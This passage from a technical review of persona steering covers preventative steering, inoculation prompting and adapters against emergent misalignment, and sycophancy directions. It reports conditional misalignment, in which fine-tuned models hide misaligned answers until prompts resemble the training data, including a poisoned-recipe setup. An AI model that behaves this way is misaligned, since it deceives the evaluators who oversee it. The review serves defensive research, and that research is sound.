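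To average over such different traits, the team rescaled each result. Suppose a model answers in French 10% of the time before training and 90% after training on harmless French data. A method that reaches 70% scores (70 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.75 for the wanted trait. The unwanted trait is scored similarly, from 0 for the original model to 1 for a model trained on the harmful data with no defence.

On average, the three adapter methods formed the Pareto frontier:

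| Method | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter | Less than with preventative steering or inoculation prompting | Strongly suppressed |
| Adapter with one gate | About the same as with preventative steering | Less than with preventative steering |
| Adapter with paired gates | About the same as with no defence | About the same as with preventative steering |

Among the older methods, preventative steering and inoculation prompting had the best trade-offs. Concept ablation fine-tuning did worse on average, and the KL penalty did worst, even with its best setting picked for each setup.

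The confidence intervals are wide, and Riché and colleagues say it is unclear how much better the adapters are than the strongest older methods. Results also varied a lot between setups. The comparison if anything favored preventative steering and inoculation prompting, because in four of the nine setups the team reported the best of three versions of each but made no such selection for its adapters.

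Models trained with the plain or single-gate adapter were about as coherent as models trained on harmless data, or more so. Models trained with the paired-gate version were less coherent than the harmless-data models in three setups, but never clearly less coherent than a model with no defence.

The methods differed most clearly on traits that a prompt can't bring out. In one setup, a Llama model was trained on French encoded with a letter-shifting cipher, with the aim of teaching it French but not the cipher. An inoculation prompt that asked for the cipher was useless because the model didn't yet know how to use it. Across three such setups, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, while preventative steering worked in two and the adapters worked in all three.

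### Misalignment that returns under certain prompts

All these curves rely on standard test questions, which a model can pass while still being misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, because it appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

One study fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. It then asked general questions twice, once normally and once with a system prompt telling the model to put its answer in a Python string.

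| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, normal | GPT-4o, Python string | GPT-4.1, normal | GPT-4.1, Python string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A mixture with only 10% harmless data seemed to solve the problem on the normal questions. Interleaving is the same kind of defence, so its low misalignment rates in the study by Kaczér and colleagues may also hide misalignment that would appear on prompts they did not test.

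Training on harmless conversations after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, didn't fix this either. After 10,000 harmless examples, Dubiński and colleagues still found misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues.

A capability benchmark wouldn't reveal the problem. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and matched the original on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. But when a user's complaint about being bored on a road trip was changed to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

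Inoculation prompting has the same weakness. A prompt with a similar form to the inoculation prompt can bring back the misalignment, even if it means the opposite. Riché and colleagues saw this too, with prompts such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." Dubiński and colleagues found that the effect is weaker, but still present, when the model trains on its own answers or on answers that include reasoning.

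Methods that use a vector or an adapter may be safer in this respect. A user can type something like an inoculation prompt but can't type an adapter, and once the developer has deleted the adapter, whatever the model learned to do in its presence should stay dormant. Riché and colleagues found no new triggers from the plain adapter in their three main setups for testing this. An automated auditor that held 20 conversations with each model in two of those setups also found none. In a further setup, though, the plain adapter may have left a mild trigger. The paired-gate version did leave some triggers, although they were weaker than those from inoculation prompting.

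The same reasoning should apply to preventative steering, though perhaps less strongly, because a prompt about evil moves the activations in roughly the direction of the evil vector. Dubiński and colleagues did not test it. None of these methods stops a model from misbehaving when a user openly asks it to. Riché and colleagues could still bring out the unwanted trait with a direct request after training with any of the adapters.

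Misalignment can also return with longer training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu got their good results after one pass through the data, but misalignment gradually came back over further passes, even with a strong penalty. They traced it to the penalised layer or earlier ones, where the model had apparently found other features that served the same purpose. Blocking those features as well kept misalignment lower. A defence that seems to do little harm to capability and coherence in a short run may therefore need to block more features in a long one, and perhaps do more harm as a result.

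### Steering away from the persona during training

Subtracting a persona vector at inference reduces a trait, but Drake and Eberstadt found that doing so during training had the opposite effect. They fine-tuned all the weights of two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while steering them away from the misalignment direction, then removed the steering.

| | No steering | Steered away from the persona | Steered along a random direction |
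|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, misaligned answers | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, misaligned answers | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

The results cover three training runs for each model. In the first run of the smaller model, misalignment rose from 24.0% to 37.8% at half strength and to 51.2% at full strength. Misalignment increased in every run, and random directions caused no increase, so the effect depends on this particular direction. Incoherent answers can't explain the increase, because they lower the misalignment rate in this study.

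The one-dimensional example predicts this for s = −4. Fitting the data still requires a certain level of the trait, so the weights must produce extra to overcome the steering, and the excess appears once the steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt offer much the same explanation.

Removing the direction during training had a different effect. The same researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with a LoRA adapter and ablated the persona direction throughout. Afterward, 2.0% of the model's coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they ablated a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the control. Ablation sets the projection onto the persona direction to zero regardless of the weights, so weight changes that would increase that projection don't reduce the training loss.

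Drake and Eberstadt attribute the contrast to the data. They think the persona is a convenient shortcut for learning insecure code, but part of the solution when the training answers are openly harmful. But the two experiments also used different edits and different kinds of fine-tuning, so the data may not be the reason. Whatever the cause, a developer who gets the sign wrong during training can double the misalignment, and would see no warning of it while the steering was still on.

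### How far the two sets of curves differ

The curves differ in shape as well as height. At inference, a stronger edit removes more of the trait until the text starts to break down. With preventative steering, the deployed model was usually more coherent than one with no defence, but it learned less from its training.

For hallucination, steering at inference lost 56 points of new knowledge, while preventative steering during training lost 14. For emergent misalignment, two separate experiments on Qwen2.5-7B allow a rough comparison, since both trained the model on subtly bad medical advice and reduced misalignment to 2.5%. Vetter and colleagues steered at inference, and incoherence stayed at roughly its earlier level of 8%. Kaczér and colleagues used preventative steering with a coefficient of 1, and 2.8% of the answers were incoherent. The undefended models and the test questions differed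 slightly, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

Both comparisons involve a small model that learned by imitation. In reinforcement learning, the ranking could well be reversed. A developer could train the model normally, reach 90.7% on the maths problems and then steer it at inference. The model would score higher than with preventative steering at a coefficient of 1 as long as steering at inference lowered its score by less than about 25 points. Kaczér and colleagues did not measure how large that drop would be.

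## Judging what the costs say about the persona direction

The same direction can look harmful or harmless depending on how researchers steer along it. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama towards honesty, constant steering badly damaged its ordinary answers. The mirror method, which used the same direction, did much less harm. Readers could cite one result or the other as proof of opposite conclusions about whether the direction is tangled up with everything else the model does.

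### What a clean direction would have to do

A persona direction is clean if moving activations along it changes the trait and little else. Testing this requires specifying how far the activations move, on which inputs, which other behaviours count, and how much those behaviours may change. For example, a testable claim might be that subtracting up to 10 units of the vector lowers the malice score by at least 50 points and changes no score on a named list of tasks by more than two points.

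The claim can also be about one particular vector or about the trait. Evidence that a vector is poor isn't necessarily evidence against the trait, because the model may contain a clean vector for the same trait.

A direction can have a specific effect on its trait and still affect other abilities. Raj compared 109 steering settings with three kinds of control: random vectors of the same length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and random vectors that disrupted unrelated text equally. The real vectors shifted the probability of the targeted answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the controls hardly changed it, so the effect on the trait was specific to the real vectors. But GSM8K scores fell under the settings chosen at Raj's 3-point limit, so those vectors probably harmed arithmetic too.

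Whether a persona causes the misbehaviour in the first place is a further question, which the cost of steering can't answer.

### The argument from cost

The objection to persona directions can be written as a short argument:

1. If a persona direction were clean, removing the trait along it would cost little.
2. Removing the trait along it costs a lot.
3. Therefore, the persona direction is not clean.

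The argument is valid, but neither premise holds in general. Some edits that remove a trait do a lot of damage, while others do very little, such as steering OpenAI's assistant feature or the few attention heads that Izawa and colleagues used. The least damaging edit is the most informative, because every measured loss includes whatever damage the method itself adds. If three methods suppress a trait equally and lose 16, 5 and 1 points on a benchmark, the unavoidable loss on that benchmark is at most one point. If the least damaging method uses a different vector, though, its small loss shows only that the trait can be suppressed with little damage, and the original vector may still be a bad one.

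Removing even a clean direction can harm capability or coherence. In the worked example near the start, constant steering with a perfect vector would still have pushed the ordinary token from 1 to −9, far outside its usual range. Some tasks also need the trait itself. For example, a model that can't express malice will probably write duller villains.

Noticeable damage from steering is weak evidence that the direction is unclean. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that a direction is clean, and thinks constant steering would do noticeable damage 90% of the time with an unclean direction and 70% with a clean one. Seeing the damage should lower their confidence that the direction is clean only to 44%. A useful test has to give different results depending on where the damage comes from.

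| Source of the cost | Test | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Activations pushed outside their usual range | Steer with a random vector of the same size | The random vector does similar damage |
| A poorly estimated vector | Compare a better vector at the same coherence | The better vector changes the trait more |
| Real overlap between the trait and useful behaviour | Examine how ordinary text varies along the direction | Removing that variation harms ordinary answers |

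### Damage from the size of the push

If a random vector of the same length does as much damage as the persona vector, the damage comes from pushing activations at all. If the persona vector does more damage, the result is harder to interpret. Nadaf's persona directions broke far more answers than a random vector did at the same strength. Those directions could overlap with useful features, or later layers could be more sensitive to movement along them than along a random one.

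Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, correct for this by matching disruption instead of length. For a small push of strength c along a unit vector v, the change in the model's next-word probabilities, measured as KL divergence, is approximately

KL ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

where F is a matrix describing how sensitive those probabilities are to movement in each direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for a persona vector as for a random one, the persona vector needs only half the strength to cause the same disruption.

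The team tested a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, comparing it with 320 vectors of each of three kinds. They set every vector's strength so that all of them disrupted neutral text equally, then scored how far each one moved the model from the sycophantic answer towards the truthful one. The anti-sycophancy vector moved the score by 4.23.

| Comparison vectors | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Vectors that beat the real one | Vectors with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.5 |
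|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Rebuilt after randomly swapping the labels within pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The fully random vectors are the usual control and the easiest to beat, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to the real vector and to almost anything else of interest. The relabelled vectors are a harder test, and the real vector didn't clear the strict statistical threshold that the team had set in advance. This isn't good evidence against the real vector, though, because the four relabelled vectors that beat it were partial copies of it, each with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.80.

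The effect of steering with a random vector also depends on the model. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B against sycophancy with a standard difference-of-means vector and with ten random vectors of the same length. In Gemma, the random vectors achieved about a quarter of the standard vector's average reduction in sycophancy. In Qwen they achieved more than half, though results varied widely between vectors. Without this control, a researcher who tested only Qwen would credit the sycophancy direction with an effect that many directions share.

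Comparing the effects of adding and subtracting a vector can suggest whether it carries something the model uses for a task. For small pushes, the change in a capability score is roughly a slope term, which reverses when the sign of the steering reverses, plus a curvature term, which doesn't. Suppose subtracting the vector lowers a test score by 6 points and adding it lowers the score by 2. The average drop of 4 points is the curvature term. The slope term is 2 points, which deepen the drop when the vector is subtracted and reduce it when the vector is added. This dependence on sign suggests that the vector carries something the model uses for the task.

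Much of the damage reported so far occurs whether the model is steered toward a trait or away from it. Wu and Henriksson found that steering either way lowered the quality of school answers for many traits, and Xu and colleagues found that utility peaked near zero steering. In Raj's experiments, the loss of fluency closely followed the size of the push relative to the activations (a rank correlation of 0.82). These results fit damage from pushing activations outside their usual range. They don't rule out overlap between the persona direction and a useful feature, because that feature may already be at its best level, so that moving it either way does harm. For example, a model becomes unreliable if it changes its mind too readily or if it never does.

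### Damage from a poorly estimated vector

Noise can make a difference of means miss the trait's true direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines how well the differences within individual pairs of examples agree. If they point in various directions, averaging largely cancels them out. In the datasets that produced the least effective vectors, a typical difference was more than four times as long as the final vector.

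At a ratio of four, averaging 100 pairs gives a vector a little over 20 degrees from the true average if the disagreements between pairs are independent. That is about the same tilt as in the earlier worked example. With 1,000 pairs, the error falls to about 7 degrees.

More examples won't remove a consistent bias, such as evil answers always being blunter than good ones. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) treat the difference of means as a mix of several concepts and train a small sparse autoencoder to separate them. Their vector for unsafe answers contained components related to rejecting requests, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

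*Steer Like the LLM* gives the best measure of how much the vector and the edit matter. Its baseline is constant steering with a difference of means. The alternative learns to copy what a successful prompt does inside the model:

1. Ask for the trait in the prompt, and keep only answers that show it and are coherent.
2. Run each answer through the model twice, with and without the request in the prompt, and record the difference in activations at every token.
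3. Train a steering vector z, together with a rule for how strongly to apply it to each token, so that the steered activations match the prompted ones as closely as possible.

Step 2 reveals why constant steering is a crude imitation of a prompt. The prompt changes some tokens a lot and others hardly at all. Its effect is greatest at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn either towards the trait or away from it. The learned edit allows for this:

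h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

The values of w and b are learned during training. A token receives 0.8αz if its value of w·h + b is 0.8, and nothing if that value is negative.

The experiment also included a learned vector applied at constant strength, to separate the effect of the vector from that of the rule. The scores below are averages for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with each method tuned to a coherence score of 80. All three methods steered only the response tokens, at one layer.

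| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: trait score | Qwen2.5-7B: trait score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, constant strength | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Learned vector, constant strength | 87.9 | 73.5 |
| Learned vector, strength set for each token | 99.1 | 87.2 |

On Llama, the trait score nearly doubled at the same coherence. About 38 of the 49 points gained came from replacing the difference of means with a learned vector, and the other 11 from varying the strength. So the difference of means was a poor vector there, and someone who judged the traits by it would have greatly overestimated how much steering them reduces coherence. On Qwen, the whole gain came from varying the strength and none from learning the vector.

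Constant strength isn't always a handicap either. Constant steering reached 98.9 on Llama and 96.1 on Qwen when the learned vectors acted at every layer instead of one. Some of the damage blamed on constant steering may come from making the whole change at a single layer.

Better methods produced the same traits far more strongly without losing more coherence, so much of the cost in these tests came from the method. But the experiment added traits instead of suppressing them, and it didn't test for loss of knowledge or reasoning. The learned vector also isn't necessarily a purer representation of the trait, because it was trained to reproduce everything the prompt changed, which could include tone and length.

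At the higher coherence that ordinary prompting achieved, the best single-layer method still scored lower than the prompt on Llama (76.5 versus 95.7). Only methods that steered every layer matched the prompt or came close.

### How ordinary text varies along the direction

Of the three sources, only overlap would be a problem for every vector for a trait. If the model also uses the direction for something else when processing ordinary text, the text's projections onto the direction should vary with that other thing, and removing the variation should do harm. Both effects need to be shown, because later layers may ignore the variation.

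Lu and colleagues measured something relevant to the first part. They computed the main directions along which the vectors for their several hundred characters differ, and called the space these directions span persona space. Across 18,777 ordinary assistant responses from a chat dataset, between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variation in activations lay within that space, depending on the model.

So models' ordinary answers vary a good deal within persona space, not just the ones they give when playing a pirate or a demon. An edit that disturbed the whole space would disturb ordinary answers too, which is a reason to expect side effects from removing many persona directions at once. The figures are much weaker evidence about removing a single trait, because they cover the whole space and one direction for malice might account for very little of the variation. Some of the variation may also reflect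 harmless differences in persona, since a good assistant sounds different when consoling someone than when fixing code.

The second part needs an experiment. Researchers could set the projection of every token in ordinary text to the average for such text:

h′ = h + (ρ̄ − ρ)v

Here ρ is the token's projection and ρ̄ is the average. Five tokens with projections of 14, 18, 20, 22 and 26 would all end up at 20. This removes all the information along the direction while keeping every projection at a normal value, so it largely avoids pushing activations out of range. If the model still answers well, ordinary text doesn't depend on that direction. If the model answers badly, either the trait overlaps with something useful or the vector is tilted towards something useful. Repeating the test with a better vector would help to tell which.

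Activation capping comes close to this test. It appears to remove much of the lower half of the usual range along the Assistant Axis, and scores on four benchmarks hardly changed. The target method's failure on Llama's neutral tokens isn't evidence of overlap, because the method moved those tokens far beyond the honest average and out of their normal range.

### Sycophancy and genuine agreement

Sycophancy is the trait for which overlap is most plausible, since a model may give the same kind of answer whether the user it agrees with is mistaken or correct. Ma and colleagues saw the trade-off between resisting insistence and accepting evidence under both training and steering, so it is hard to attribute to either method alone.

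Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that the overlap depends on the layer. They used sums and simple facts that the model demonstrably knew, and had a user assert either the right answer or a wrong one. Agreeing with the wrong answer counted as sycophantic agreement, and agreeing with the right one as genuine agreement. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each kind of agreement and compared the two in Qwen3-30B.

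In layers 2 to 10, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The early layers seem to represent only that the model is agreeing, while later ones seem to represent whether it should. A vector taken from layer 8 would probably suppress both kinds of agreement, while one from layer 25 could suppress sycophantic agreement without affecting genuine agreement. Exaggerated praise had a separate direction throughout.

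Steering supported this, because from about layer 20 onwards, adding the sycophantic direction made the model endorse false claims without much changing how often it endorsed true ones. However, the unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim in this test, so there was almost no sycophancy to suppress. The experiment shows that researchers can add sycophantic agreement without much affecting agreement with true claims, which makes separate removal likely but doesn't demonstrate it.

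These results needn't conflict with those of Ma and colleagues. When a model already knows the answer, it can use that knowledge to tell a true claim from a false one. When it is mistaken or unsure, it has to judge the user's evidence, and the mechanism it uses may be much closer to the one that makes it give in. If so, steering can remove sycophancy cleanly on easy facts, but not in the arguments where a user most needs the model to consider their evidence.

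Kelkar and colleagues compared the standard sycophancy vector with vectors for three critical characters, Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, which Lu and colleagues had computed for another purpose. On questions about philosophical opinions, the character vectors achieved on average 68% of the standard vector's reduction in sycophancy on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. They were all nearly perpendicular to the standard vector (absolute cosine similarities below 0.17), so a model can have several quite different directions that suppress the same trait. If steering along one of them reduces capability or coherence, the loss may come from that direction rather than from suppressing sycophancy.

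A conference abstract for *Playing Devil's Advocate* reported that the character vectors kept the model accurate when the user was right and the standard vector did not. That would have been direct evidence of overlap in the standard vector, but the revised paper withdraws the comparison. The original scoring looked for keywords and marked the standard vector's answers as correct on only 9 of 16 simple claims, counting an answer that plainly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging. When an AI reviewer regraded the answers by whether they contained the right fact, the unsteered model and the models steered with the standard, Skeptic and Judge vectors all scored 16 out of 16.

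The apparent loss of accuracy was therefore a measurement error. But the regraded result is only weak evidence that steering preserves accuracy. A test of sixteen easy facts would miss most losses, the reviewer knew which vector had produced each answer, and about two thirds of the saved answers across all conditions had reached the storage limit and may have been cut short.

### Changes in behaviour that nobody targeted

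*SteeringSafety* looks for side effects more widely. It uses five methods to steer three models to reduce hallucination, reduce bias or remove refusals, and measures the effects on other behaviors with 18 datasets. It summarizes these side effects as "entanglement", the square root of the average squared change across the untargeted tests. For example, changes of −2, 2, 0 and 12 points would give an entanglement of about 6.2. Squaring removes the sign, so an unplanned improvement counts the same as a loss of the same size.

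Average entanglement was below 2% for reasoning in every case. It was above 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% in the other two models for social behaviours such as sycophancy and for moral and political judgement. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. A researcher who checked only reasoning would have concluded that these vectors had almost no side effects.

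The results show that many steering vectors affect behaviours other than their target, but they don't establish that the traits themselves overlap. The side effects differed between models and even between vectors for the same behaviour in the same model. If hallucination and political opinion relied on the same mechanisms in the model, good vectors for hallucination should affect political opinion consistently. The side effects also depended on steering strength. The benchmark normally rejects settings that disrupt harmless text too much, and dropping that rule often more than doubled the entanglement between behaviours.

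The paper suggests, without testing the idea, that models may pack more concepts into their activations than there are dimensions, so that unrelated concepts share neurons and any edit to one disturbs others. Many of the most consistent side effects came from removing refusals, which makes a model less safe, so they are a poor guide to the side effects of removing malice or dishonesty.

Side effects are much better evidence of overlap if they persist across several good vectors and different kinds of edit, and appear even at low strengths. The trade-off Ma and colleagues found in sycophancy comes closest to meeting these conditions. Hallucination is another candidate, because steering against it has lowered MMLU scores and suppressed newly learned facts. But nobody has yet shown that these effects persist with better vectors and gentler edits.

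Comparing the vectors' directions can't replace these tests. Raj measured how steering each of seven behaviours affected the other six at several depths in four models, for a total of 1,176 measurements. Vectors that pointed the same way had a weak tendency to shift behaviour the same way (rank correlation 0.29), but how closely they aligned hardly predicted the size of the side effect (0.04). Even perpendicular directions can interfere with each other, because later layers may combine them.

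### When a low cost proves little

Conversely, a small measured loss in capability or coherence doesn't show that the persona direction affects only the intended trait if the tests are insensitive. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an example.

The team fine-tuned three models on hallucinated answers while applying preventative steering with a hallucination vector, then removed the vector and tested the models. The usual measures of damage stayed flat, but how often the models answered harmful requests changed a great deal.

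| Model | Harmful requests answered, no steering | Harmful requests answered, coefficient 3 | Hallucination score, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

As the coefficient rose, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points and coherence stayed level or rose slightly. Those measures suggested few side effects, but the vector changed how often the models answered harmful requests by 39 to 85 points, far more than it changed hallucination, the trait it was supposed to target.

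This side effect was welcome. The hallucinated training data may have weakened the models' refusals, and the vector may have partly prevented that. Each result comes from a single training run. Still, the vector clearly affected more than hallucination, and neither the MMLU nor the coherence scores showed this. Tang and colleagues found smaller changes with a sycophancy vector, and these differed between safety tests. The larger Qwen model showed no overall change on one test, but on another the share of unsafe requests it answered rose from 42% to 59%.

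A cost can also look low because the edit rarely acts. Suppose a model answers 80% of benchmark questions correctly, and a gated edit acts on 2% of the questions and makes half of the correct answers there wrong. The score falls by 0.8 points, which is well within the margin of error for 1,000 questions. Applied to every question, the same edit would cut the score to 40%. The small loss supports using the gated edit, but it is almost no evidence that the direction is clean.

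Researchers can check for this by counting the tokens the edit changes and reporting the loss on the affected answers separately. They can also force the gate open on ordinary text, but the edit must then keep projections within their normal range, or it will do damage for a different reason. Constant steering towards honesty pushes already honest tokens out of that range, so the damage it did to Llama doesn't show whether the honesty direction is clean. The milder damage from the mirror method doesn't show this either, because that method leaves many ordinary tokens unchanged or barely moves them. Setting ordinary tokens to their average projection would be a fairer test, since it changes nearly every token without giving any of them an unusual value.
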